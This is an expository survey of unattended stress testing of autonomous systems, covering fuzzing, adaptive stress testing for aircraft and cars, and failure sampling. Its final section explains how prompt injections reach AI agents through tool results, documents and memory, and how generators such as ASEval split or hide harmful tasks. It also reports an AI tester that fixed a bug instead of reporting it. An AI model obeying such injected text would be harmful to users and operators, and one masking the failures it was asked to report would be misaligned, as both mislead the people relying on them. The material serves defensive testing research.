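# Unattended stress testing of autonomous systems: how scenarios are generated and what coverage and stability measures show

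## What an unattended stress test consists of

Stress testing means running a system under harder conditions than it normally meets to find out whether and how it fails. Software engineers have long stress-tested web servers and databases, and they now also test autonomous systems, which choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars, aircraft collision-avoidance software and AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, calls a software tool and reads the result.

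A stress test is unattended when programs generate the hard conditions, run the system in them and check whether it failed. People define what counts as a failure, set the budget and read the report at the end, but they don't pick individual cases or watch the runs.

### Stress testing and its neighbours

ISTQB, an international body that certifies software testers, describes two forms of stress testing in its *Certified Tester Foundation Level Specialist Syllabus Performance Testing* (2018). Testers either raise the load to the system's specified limits and beyond, or reduce resources such as memory, bandwidth and computing capacity. The ISO definition reprinted in *stress testing*, a glossary entry by the testing firm imbus, is slightly stricter, requiring load above the specified capacity or resources below the specified minimum. A system that fails under those conditions may still meet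 its specification, so how it fails matters as much as the failure itself.

Load testing checks that the system copes as load rises towards, but not beyond, its anticipated peak. *A Survey on Load Testing of Large-Scale Software Systems* (Jiang and Hassan, 2015) defines load as the rate of incoming requests. Soak testing, which ISTQB calls endurance testing, keeps a system running for a long time to expose slow problems such as memory leaks. Reliability testing, as defined in imbus' *The software testing technical terms*, measures how often failures occur under stated conditions over a stated period. One test can be several of these at once.

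### The running example: 200 days in a warehouse

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle a warehouse's orders. The agent reads customer orders and supplier emails, checks stock, buys goods and books carriers. It also keeps notes in a file, because the full history won't fit into its model's input. Before giving it a real warehouse, the company runs it in a simulated one for 200 simulated days. At 40 tool calls a day, one run takes 8,000 steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes shorter agent loops, which last for dozens or hundreds of steps.

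The company can make the run hard with hostile inputs, such as an email that looks like a regular supplier's and asks for payment to a new bank account. Some of these inputs don't involve an attacker, such as an order for minus three pallets. The idea comes from fuzzing, an automated way of testing programs with odd inputs. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines it as running a program on inputs from a space that extends beyond the inputs the program expects.

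Scarce resources are another kind of stress. For example, the carrier's booking service stops responding, cash runs low, or the company caps how much text the model may process in a day.

Long operation is another source of stress, even when no single day looks unusual. For example, an agent might write down the wrong delivery time for a supplier on day 12 and keep reading that note for months.

These stresses interact. The wrong delivery time may do almost no harm until day 160, when another supplier closes and every order depends on the supplier in the note. UCLA's *Load and Stress Testing*, a course reading, similarly says that the errors remaining in mature software tend to appear only under a combination of unlikely circumstances. It recommends making events that normally happen once or twice a year happen hundreds of times a minute, in combination, on many machines for several months.

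Reliability engineers use a similar division. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) list three ways to make failures in AI systems appear sooner: more task cycles, corrupted or adversarial input data, and a harsher environment, such as one with tool faults. These closely but not exactly match long operation, hostile inputs and scarce resources. Developers have not spread their effort evenly over the three. Huo and colleagues cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only about 7–8% of tests address security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those address security.

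### The loop, part by part

An unattended stress test of an autonomous system has the same parts as fuzzing, which Manès and colleagues reduce to a short algorithm. After setup, the algorithm repeats these steps: choose a configuration, generate test cases from it, run the program on them and judge each run, update the configurations based on the results, and decide whether to continue.

The generator produces scenarios, each of which is a test case consisting of a starting state, a task, and the conditions imposed during the run. Human testers used to write these by hand. Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *SpecOps* that creating the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a well-known set of computer tasks for agents, took more than 1,800 person-hours, or nearly five hours per task. A generator can be a simple program that alters old inputs at random, or it can be a language model. In *GuardianAgentBench*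 (2026), a model reads an agent's instructions and tool descriptions, then writes user requests, simulated tool responses, and the sequence of tool calls that would satisfy each request. Changing the tool responses produces an adversarial version of the scenario. People then check the scenarios and reject invalid ones, so this test is not fully unattended. Without human review, another program has to catch the invalid scenarios, or some recorded failures will come from tasks that nobody could have completed.

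The next component is the execution environment, where the run happens. Scripts or a simulator now install the system, fill the database and restore everything afterwards, which a tester used to do. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), on automated stress tests for ships, sets out the usual structure. At each time step, the system receives an observation, which never shows the environment's full state, and responds. The environment then changes according to that response and any disturbances. A disturbance is anything the test changes during a run, such as sensor noise, a hostile message or a failed tool. Deliberately causing errors, delays or lost resources is called fault injection. In the warehouse, the simulator tracks the true stock, while the agent sees only a stock report, which a disturbance can falsify.

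A stress test can use simulated tools or real software. Ahmed and colleagues run agents on real software because simulated tools can behave in ways real ones do not, but an error in a real environment can have real effects.

The system under test is the whole autonomous system: the model, its tools, its memory and the agent harness. The harness is the ordinary software that passes inputs to the model, executes its tool calls and stores its state. Pan and colleagues insist that test evidence applies only to the exact configuration tested, and that the affected parts must be tested again after a prompt or tool changes. Ahmed and colleagues use a testing agent instead of a human tester to operate the system during a run. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard and monitors the screen.

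A model used as the tester can make a kind of mistake that a human tester would rarely make. Ahmed and colleagues had AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, test whether another agent could back up a folder. When the other agent returned an error, AutoGPT treated it as a problem to solve and tried to make the backup itself, so the bug went unreported. In their own design, Ahmed and colleagues give each phase of testing to a separate agent with a narrow task, which keeps the agent that runs the test from repairing what it is supposed to test.

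After the run, an oracle, which is a rule, a program or a model, determines whether the run counts as a failure. It checks only for what someone built it to check, whereas a human tester could notice a problem that no one had thought to forbid. Early fuzzers looked only for crashes. Rules for aircraft can be exact. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that two planes must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. "Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list" is just as easy to check. It is much harder to check whether an agent's reply to an angry customer was acceptable, since many different replies would be. Ahmed and colleagues' system found 164 true bugs with an F1 score of 0.89. That score combines the share of reported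 bugs that are real with the share of real bugs reported. A perfect score is 1, so even a good oracle raises some false alarms or misses some failures.

Another rule picks the next scenario. An experienced tester who sees a near miss tries something close to it, and programs imitate this with feedback from earlier runs. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code, and searches for aircraft failures favour disturbances that brought two planes closer together. In the warehouse, the feedback could be the lowest cash balance of each run. The absence of a person probably matters most at this step. *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers in which people monitor or steer a fuzzing campaign while it runs. People step in because automated search gets stuck and the reason is rarely clear. Language models have begun to do some of this steering, for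 instance by writing new network messages when progress stalls, but Yu and colleagues warn that models also produce invalid inputs and cannot be held accountable for them.

Finally, an unattended test needs a limit on each run and on the campaign, meaning all the runs together. In *ARIA* (2026), a framework in which agents test car infotainment systems, a run ends with the status "error" if it reaches its maximum number of steps without achieving the objective. Another agent then writes the report that a tester would have written from notes. Corso and colleagues end a campaign when they find a failure or when the tests have sufficiently covered the space of possible scenarios. However, agent testing has no widely accepted standard for sufficient coverage, as Huo and colleagues point out. Often the budget will set the limit. Ahmed and colleagues' tests take just under eight minutes and cost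 up to 73 cents each. At that rate, one machine running them in sequence completes about 180 a day for up to about $130, far fewer than hundreds of rare events a minute.

### Two senses of "no human in the loop"

People call a stress test unattended when the system acts without a supervisor, as the warehouse agent does when it pays a supplier without anyone approving the payment. They also use the term when the test itself runs without a supervisor, as when a thousand scenarios execute overnight.

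An unattended test and an autonomous system can each occur without the other. *ARIA* tests a car's infotainment system, which in normal use does little until a person touches the screen. The test is unattended because an agent plays the driver. Conversely, an engineer can watch every run of a warehouse agent that works entirely by itself. In the warehouse stress test described here, the agent is autonomous and the test is unattended.

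The distinction matters most for systems that sometimes ask for help. Suppose an agent needs a manager's approval for purchases above $10,000. An unattended test has no manager, so the test itself must supply the answer. Approving every request removes the safeguard from the test, while refusing every request may keep the agent from ever reaching the risky situations. A simulated manager is more realistic, but the result then depends partly on how closely it resembles a real one. The oracle also needs a rule for scoring requests for help. Pan and colleagues argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises an unsupported conclusion and passes the matter to a human. An oracle that checks only for completed orders would mark that as a failure.

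### What a failure proves, and what its absence supports

Finding a failure proves that it can happen. Corso and colleagues call the series of disturbances that produced it a counterexample, and a single one is enough to refute the claim that the system always keeps a safety rule. The proof assumes that the oracle judged correctly, and it applies directly only to the simulator, so engineers still have to ask whether the same conditions could occur in the real world. With an AI agent, the failure may not recur when they repeat the scenario, because the model's outputs vary, but this doesn't change the fact that it can happen.

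A test that finds no failure supports only a limited claim about the conditions tested. If the agent survives 100 runs in which one carrier at a time goes offline, the company has learned something about single outages over 200 simulated days, but little about two carriers failing together or about day 300. More runs of the same kind allow a tighter statistical bound on the failure rate, but they do not extend the claim to other conditions.

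Some rules cannot fail in a finite test. Corso and colleagues distinguish safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. "Every order ships eventually" is a liveness property. An order still waiting on day 200 does not violate it, since it might ship on day 201. A tester has to add a deadline, as in "every order ships within five days", before any run can violate the rule.

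### Operational profile and hazard rate

Testers need to know how a system is really used before they can draw conclusions about real use from test results. An operational profile lists the conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. In StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, John Musa, one of the founders of software reliability engineering, gives the example of a call-forwarding service. The operation "process fax call" received 85 of the 500 test cases, or 17%, in line with the profile. A National Academies Press volume states the principle more generally and adds that the description must include infrequent and exceptional conditions as well as typical ones.

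A stress test departs from the profile on purpose. If fraudulent emails make up one in 10,000 of the warehouse's real messages and one in five of the test's, then the share of failed test runs is not the failure rate the company should expect. Corso and colleagues define the failure probability as an average over disturbances, each weighted by its likelihood in the real environment:

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p(x)

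Here x is the series of disturbances in one run, f(x) is what happens as a result, ψ is the rule the system must follow, and the bracket equals 1 if the run violates that rule and 0 otherwise. The distribution p(x) encodes the operational profile. Without p(x), a campaign can show which failures exist but not how often to expect them.

The hazard rate shows how risk changes with time, which the profile leaves out. It is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. Suppose the company starts 100 runs and 80 have not failed by the start of day 150. If four of those fail that day, the hazard rate is four in 80, or 5% per simulated day, because the 20 runs that failed earlier no longer count. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a chapter of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, compares the rate to a speedometer reading, which is true for one instant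 and may differ in the next. NIST uses the term only for things that fail once and are not repaired, so it fits a test that ends each run at its first failure. For an agent that someone restarts after every crash, the right measure is the rate at which failures recur.

A rising hazard rate makes short tests misleading. NIST gives the example of a fuel pump whose hazard rate grows with use. By its formula, about 30% of these pumps fail within five years, but only about 3% fail in the first year. An engineer who watched the pumps for one year and assumed a constant rate would predict that roughly 15% would fail within five years, half the true figure. The company can learn whether an AI agent's hazard rate rises, falls or stays level over 200 days only by running the agent that long.

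## Searching a simulator for failures

The simplest way to find failures is to feed a system abnormal values until it misbehaves. This is good at finding broken message handling and missing checks, but bad at finding failures that need an unlucky series of ordinary events, such as small sensor errors that add up to a collision. To find those, researchers use a program that chooses the disturbances step by step and learns from earlier runs which choices bring the system closer to failing.

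### Abnormal values: ASTAA

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University built ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures). In *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software*, Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2018) describe five years of using it on 17 robots, vehicles and robotics libraries. According to *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, a description by NREC, the centre that developed the tool, ASTAA works through a system's external interfaces, so testers don't need the source code.

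A robot's software consists of parts, such as a map builder, a planner and a motor controller, that send each other messages. The testing tool ASTAA intercepts these messages while the robot runs, changes some values and lets everything else through. Each test case specifies a message type, the field to change, its new value, and when the change starts and ends. ASTAA picks the times at random and takes the values from a dictionary of values known to cause trouble, such as the largest integer a machine can store, or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations like dividing zero by zero).

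Changing live messages works better than inventing new ones. Robots need constant feedback from their surroundings, and many bugs appear only in a particular state, such as when a vehicle is in reverse. Hutchison and colleagues found that a bug often required 10 to 14 message fields to meet specific conditions. A program writing messages from scratch would almost never meet all of these conditions, but normal traffic already meets most of them. Of the more than 150 bugs they analysed, 42% needed only one bad value in one field.

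One robot compared its current speed with a limit. Every such comparison with NaN ("not a number") is false, so when the speed reading became NaN, the limit check never triggered and the robot kept accelerating. A monitor that detects only crashes would miss this, so ASTAA also checks for violations of safety rules that engineers take from the system's documentation. In one system with written safety rules, 64% of the bugs broke a rule without causing a crash or freeze.

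These percentages describe the bugs that ASTAA found. A tool that changes a few values at a time will mostly find faults that a few values can trigger, so the figures can't show how many faults have more complicated triggers.

### Why random sampling rarely reaches rare failures

Testers can also draw disturbances at random from a model of the real environment, run the system and count the failures. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, is unbiased but very slow when failures are rare.

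In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues measured how long it takes to find rare failures by running a simulator repeatedly. In one of their problems, a simulated lunar lander receives slightly wrong readings of its position and orientation and fails if it touches down outside the pad. They ran it two billion times, which took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, and estimated a failure probability of 5.6 in 10 million, or an average of one failure per 1.8 million runs. At that rate, a tester who stopped after a million runs would have a 57% chance of seeing no failures.

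Long runs make failures harder to find because a failure may depend on the order of events. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Random sampling also makes no use of near misses. If the lander comes down an inch inside the edge of the pad in one run, the next run is no more likely to use similar disturbances.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses those near misses. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out the method and applies it to aircraft. The method searches for the most likely failure, because in many settings some failure is always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into your lane too late for any driving software to prevent the crash, and engineers would learn little from a search that returned such cases.

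The method describes the test as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of making decisions in sequence. The model has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Solving the process means finding a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

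Here the decision-maker is the test program, which these papers call the solver. The system under test is part of the solver's environment. A state is the state of the whole simulator, and an action is a disturbance x, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of direction. After each action, the simulator moves the system and its surroundings forward by one step. The solver's task is to

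maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … , subject to the run ending in a failure

where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s, according to the tester's model of the environment. Lee and colleagues turn this into a reward with three cases:

- R(s, x) = R_E if the run has ended in a failure
- R(s, x) = −d if the run has ended without a failure
- R(s, x) = log p(x | s) at every other step

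R_E is a constant of zero or more. The miss distance d measures how close the run came to failing, for instance by the smallest gap between two aircraft. The search is much faster with d because the solver can use it to rank runs that don't fail. The reward uses logarithms because the solver adds up rewards, and adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods.

For example, suppose a car's distance sensor has Gaussian noise and a run lasts four steps. An error of z standard deviations has a log-likelihood of −z²/2, ignoring a constant shared by every path. One path to a collision has a single error of 4 standard deviations and three perfect readings, so its log-likelihood is −8. Another has four errors of 1.5 standard deviations, so its log-likelihood is 4 × (−1.125) = −4.5. The second path is therefore e³·⁵, or about 33, times as likely. Its errors add up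 to more (6 standard deviations against 4), but under Gaussian noise several moderate errors are much more likely than one extreme error.

The penalty for a miss has to be large enough that a likely miss doesn't score higher than a collision. A run with no sensor errors has a log-likelihood of 0, the highest possible. If the car then stops 3 metres short of the pedestrian, d is 3 and the total reward is −3. With R_E set to 0, the more likely collision scores only −4.5, so the solver would learn to add no sensor errors. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large gap between R_E and −d. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives a general version in which a failure scores 0 and a run that reaches its time limit loses a large constant, such as 10,000, plus an optional amount for its distance from failure.

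They also point out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies only to single paths, so a thousand less likely paths can together carry more risk than the most likely one. It also holds only if the solver found the most likely path, and Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that a solver can return a path that is only better than its neighbours.

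### Two solvers: tree search and neural networks

Lee and colleagues solve the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the start of the run, each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation that results. On every iteration, the algorithm starts at the root and follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q(s, x) estimates the total reward from taking branch x at node s, based on earlier runs. N(s) counts the visits to the node, N(s, x) counts how often the algorithm took that branch, and c is a constant. The second term is large for branches that the algorithm has rarely tried, which keeps the algorithm from settling on a branch too early. When the algorithm reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, it adds a node and finishes the run with random disturbances. It then uses the run's total reward to update Q along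 the path. Because the possible disturbances are endless, it adds new branches to a node only as visits to that node accumulate.

The aircraft software came as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so Lee and colleagues had the search choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier situation by replaying its seeds from the start, and engineers can replay a failure the same way.

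Deep reinforcement learning replaces the tree with a neural network. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), the network takes the simulator's state as input and outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, from which the solver draws the next disturbance. After each batch of runs, training adjusts the network to make disturbances that led to a higher reward than expected more likely. The network can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, whereas tree search learns about each seed separately because seeds with similar numbers produce unrelated disturbances.

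Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used adaptive stress testing to search for collisions across a range of starting conditions. They varied five quantities, including the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, and split each range in half, which gives 32 combinations. A single network trained on the whole range found a collision in all 32 combinations, and tree search did so in 21. This comparison favours the network, because it could start anywhere within a combination, while tree search started only from the centre. When started from the same 32 centres, the network found 25 collisions. Two other designs, which trained a separate network for each centre, found 29 and 30.

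### Near misses between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It was then being developed to replace TCAS, the existing system. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two planes come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The tests with two aircraft used 100 starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data, with 2,000 iterations of tree search on each. The solver controlled how the pilots flew until the software gave an instruction. The pilots then followed each instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, it found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain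 Monte Carlo sampling, given the same computing time as tree search on two-aircraft encounters, found none.

In one case, the software instructed a pilot to climb because his aircraft was above the other. The two planes crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before he responded, so he climbed towards the other plane from below. In another, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and followed the same climb rate, so they drew closer horizontally without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew that this could happen and were working on it.

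The 18% is the share of searches that found a near collision, and it is a poor guide to how often planes nearly collide. Each search started from positions likely to lead to trouble, and the solver then steered the encounter towards a failure. Many of the failures needed manoeuvres that pilots almost never make, such as a sudden dive at a plane passing below. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that make such blunders rarer. In the other 82 encounters, the search may have missed a near collision, or none may have been possible.

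Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. It runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The solver receives R_E if the system under test fails and loses R_E if the baseline fails. When neither fails, its reward is higher when the miss distance is small in the first simulator and large in the second. The log-likelihoods of both runs also count towards the total reward. Engineers can use this version after an update to look for situations that the old system handled and the new one does not.

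Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 had a near collision when the aircraft used ACAS X but not when they used TCAS, and 39 had the reverse. The 28 paths came from 10 encounters and the 39 from 22, so the difference is larger when counted by encounter. They call the result reassuring because it agrees with studies that used direct sampling. Those studies are better evidence of which system is safer. In one set of about six million simulated encounters, a near collision was about 20% less likely with ACAS X. The differential search adds specific cases in which the safer system does worse. In some of them, ACAS X gave its instructions too late, a side effect of a design that avoids unnecessary alerts.

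### Collisions at a pedestrian crossing

Koren and colleagues moved the method to cars. In their simulator, a car drives towards a crossing at 25 miles per hour while one or two pedestrians walk across. The solver controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of them. The driving software is deliberately simple and ignores anyone who is not yet in the road. Both solvers found collisions in all three scenarios:

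| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the road | 491 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting farther back | 1.85 million | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means a more likely path, so the network did better each time. Its speed advantage is less clear. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, but in the second scenario it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average for a single tree search by 100, the number of searches they thought necessary for confidence in the result. Without that factor, tree search needed 18,500 steps in the second scenario, far fewer than the network.

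Koren and colleagues replace the log-likelihood in the reward with −log(1 + M), where M is the Mahalanobis distance, roughly the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its expected value. They describe M as a proxy for probability, but it can rank a less likely path above a more likely one. In the four-step example, the single error of 4 standard deviations now scores −1.6 and the four errors of 1.5 score −3.7, so the path with the single error gets the higher reward even though it is 33 times less likely. The later version by Koren and Kochenderfer, which subtracts M itself, also ranks that path higher. The collisions found in these studies are therefore likely by a rough measure, but not necessarily the most likely.

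Only the second scenario exposed a fault in the car. The pedestrian walked steadily from the kerb, and the car reacted too late because it had ignored him until he stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest making the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, they blame a pedestrian who turned towards the car, so those results don't show engineers what to change.

### Falsification: searching by margin

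Falsification is an older and more general approach. Engineers write a requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually", and a program looks for a run that violates it. A true-or-false result gives the program little to go on, so it uses a numerical margin, also called robustness, which measures how close a run came to violating the requirement. For the rule "the car always stays at least 2 metres from the pedestrian", the margin is

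ρ = min over t of (distance(t) − 2)

If the car's closest distance is 5 metres, ρ is 3. If it is 1.2 metres, ρ is −0.8 and the run violates the rule. For a rule with "eventually", the program takes the maximum over time instead of the minimum. The search then tries to push ρ below zero with a standard optimisation method. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes, keeps those that lower ρ, and sometimes accepts one that raises it to avoid getting stuck.

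Lee and colleagues explain that falsification looks for the failure with the lowest margin, while adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In the sensor example, a falsifier might return four errors of 10 standard deviations, because ρ includes no penalty for extreme errors. Engineers can limit the size of disturbances, and they can also combine the two aims. The Stanford AI Lab's explanation of black-box safety validation describes a cost function that starts from the margin and favours more probable disturbances.

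The margin helps a search only if it changes gradually. In the warehouse test, the rule "The cash balance never falls below zero" has a useful margin, the lowest balance of each run. The rule "Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list" has no gradual margin because the agent either pays such an account or doesn't, so nothing indicates whether the search is getting closer to a failure.

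### Repeated failures and unavoidable crashes

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) set out to fix two known faults in adaptive stress testing. The method finds crashes that the system could not have avoided, because it rewards any collision, whoever caused it. It also keeps finding the same type of failure, because once the solver has found a likely failure, slight variations on it earn nearly as much reward.

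Corso, Du and colleagues first narrowed the definition of a failure. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that specifies a minimum safe distance between road users and how each must respond when they come closer. A driver who responds as required is not responsible for a crash. The new reward counts a collision only if the car being tested broke these rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. They trained one solver with the original reward and another with the new one, then drew 1,000 runs from each. The car was not at fault in the most common type of collision found with the original reward. With the new reward, it had broken the rules in every collision, usually for more than a quarter of the run.

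The second change rewards variety by making a new failure earn more the further its path lies from those of the best failures so far. To measure the distance between two paths, the program divides each into the same number of segments and averages the distances between the centres of corresponding segments. Corso, Du and colleagues tried this with two cars and two pedestrians, asking for 25 failures. With the original reward, all 25 involved a pedestrian walking into a car that had already stopped. With the new reward, 15 were of that type, four involved a car failing to brake enough for a pedestrian, and six involved the second car getting too close to the first.

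The search found two kinds of failure that it had previously missed, though most of the crashes it found were still unavoidable. The researchers left combining the two changes to future work. Each change also has a drawback. A responsibility rule hides crashes in which the car did everything the rules required but could have done more. A measure based on paths counts two crashes as different if they happen in different places, even when the same bug caused both.

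### Sampling many failures instead of the likeliest one

Researchers have recently tried to sample all failures in proportion to their likelihood, rather than find only the most likely one. Delecki and colleagues use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until the result resembles the training data. Their model generates the complete series of disturbances for a run, and the user specifies what margin the run should have.

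Training starts with thousands of random runs, few or none of which fail. The program measures the margin of each run and sets a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, usually half, falls below it. It trains the model on the runs below the threshold, uses the model to generate new series aimed at smaller margins, and repeats until the threshold reaches the point of failure.

Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures of each system by Monte Carlo sampling, then measured coverage, here the share of these known failures that had at least one generated failure close by. On the lunar lander, 91% of the runs from adaptive stress testing failed, but they covered only 3% of the known failures. With the diffusion model, 67% of runs failed, and they covered 88% of the known failures. On software that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, where each run involves 1,200 disturbance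 values, coverage was 98% for the diffusion model and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing.

Adaptive stress testing was designed to find one failure, so its low coverage is expected. But the lander result shows that a campaign can find many failures and still miss nearly all the ways a system fails. Calculating this kind of coverage requires a large set of known failures, which for the lander took the 520 days of computing to collect. If a system fails too rarely for testers to collect such a set, they would not know what the generator had missed.

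The lander's failures also illustrate the point about moderate errors. They fell into two groups, which seem to correspond to constant offsets in the position and orientation readings that made the lander drift.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses a diffusion model to generate sensor noise that could make a simulated car crash. Up to 21% of the generated noise series led to a collision. The study compares this with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a simple probability distribution to the worst runs. The diffusion model produced a higher share of failures in all scenarios but one. In that scenario, the cross-entropy method had the higher failure rate, but it generated too many examples of a rare type of failure and too few of others.

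A textbook covering this field, *Algorithms for Validation* by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues (2026), is due in November 2026. Kochenderfer is also an author of every study of adaptive stress testing described here, including the comparison in which the method did badly. Results from independent groups would strengthen the evidence.

### Searching the warehouse simulator

The warehouse company could use these methods for some of its disturbances, such as delivery delays. Carriers' records would give a probability for each length of delay, so a solver could choose the delays for every day and search for the most likely series that drives the cash balance below zero. Given the arithmetic in the sensor example, the solver might well find a month of slightly late deliveries before a single disastrous day.

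Cost and running time are bigger obstacles than they were for aircraft. The aircraft runs lasted at most 50 steps and the F-16 runs 200, whereas the warehouse run takes 8,000 tool calls. Lee and colleagues used 2,000 runs on a single encounter. That many warehouse runs would cost up to about $1,500 and take 11 days on one machine, even if each were as cheap and fast as Ahmed and colleagues' much shorter agent tests.

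Tree search also depends on replaying a run exactly, which may not be possible because the agent's outputs vary. The company could save the simulator's database and the agent's notes at each node and restart from there, but it would still have to repeat each branch several times to learn whether a disturbance caused a failure or the agent failed by chance.

Nobody has a reliable value of p(x | s) for hostile text such as a fraudulent email, so the company can't rank these messages by likelihood as Lee and colleagues ranked the paths of aircraft. It can still search for messages that make the agent fail, often by having a language model write them.

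## Generating adversarial inputs for AI agents

AI agents work mostly with text, which is harder to search than sensor errors. Hostile messages have no known probabilities, partly because their writers keep changing them to get past defences. Text also has no useful equivalent of a small change. A slightly larger sensor error gives a slightly worse reading, but swapping a few letters in an email usually creates a typo. An email that deceives the agent may share hardly any words with the last one the search program tried.

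A scenario for an agent also has to make sense as a whole. If a simulated manager asks the warehouse agent to compare two price lists, both lists must exist and contain prices, and the agent must have a tool that opens them. Otherwise the run fails because of a fault in the test. Random changes tend to break these connections, so recent generators usually have a language model write the scenario and other programs check that it can run.

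### How hostile text reaches an agent

Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that an agent reads, hoping that the agent will follow them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, distinguish direct injection, which comes from the agent's user, from indirect injection, which comes from material that somebody else wrote. Hostile text could reach the warehouse agent through four channels:

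- user messages, such as a chat in which a customer asks for someone else's address
- tool results, such as a reply from a carrier's booking service that contains instructions as well as a price
- documents, such as a supplier's catalogue or a web page
- stored memory, such as a false entry in the agent's own notes

Text in memory can do harm long after the attacker has gone, because the agent keeps rereading it.

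A generator needs limits on what it may change, or it will produce attacks that no outsider could carry out. For example, a supplier can write anything in its own catalogue but can't alter the agent's software. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, may change only one tool response or a few unprotected files. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks this rule, and the model gets no reward for it.

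### ASEval: turning ordinary tasks into attacks

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that writes an ordinary task and then adds an attack to it. Each test case has four parts: commands that set up the agent's workspace, a script of user messages, a plan for inserting hostile content, and the risk the case targets. If the plan is empty, the case is a normal task, which shows whether the agent can do the work at all.

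The generator starts from a risk model with 20 categories in three classes. The first class is boundary breaches, in which the agent gets past a restriction, for instance by reading files outside its folder. The second is changes to the agent's memory, settings or plug-ins that affect later sessions. The third is direct damage with tools the agent is allowed to use, such as deleting files or sending out private data.

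Ma and colleagues combined these risks with six kinds of work, including file management and data analysis. For each combination, three language models from different companies wrote harmless conversations with a natural place to insert an attack later. A program then checked that the setup commands were valid, every file the user mentioned existed and every web address worked. It repaired or discarded conversations that failed, ran the setup in an isolated environment and dropped any case whose workspace didn't start. A judge model removed near-duplicates.

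Next, another model added the attacks using perturbation operators, which are general rules for changing a conversation that the model adapts to each case. Ma and colleagues took 22 operators from earlier attacks on chatbots and designed 12 for agents, which fall into three families. The first spreads a harmful task over several turns so that no single message looks harmful. The second places hostile content in something the agent will consult as it works, such as a settings file. The third hides a harmful step among reasonable ones, or makes a request so vague that the obvious way to carry it out does damage. A vague request can do damage even without an attacker. For example, a manager might tell the warehouse agent to clear out old orders, and the agent might delete records that the accountants still need.

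The attacks arrive in a single user message (48.5% of cases), in a single tool result (30.7%) or across several turns (20.8%). For an attack through a tool result, the test software waits until the agent makes a particular call, such as opening a certain file, and then replaces the result with a hostile version. The agent can therefore do the task in its own order, but if it never makes that call, it doesn't receive the attack.

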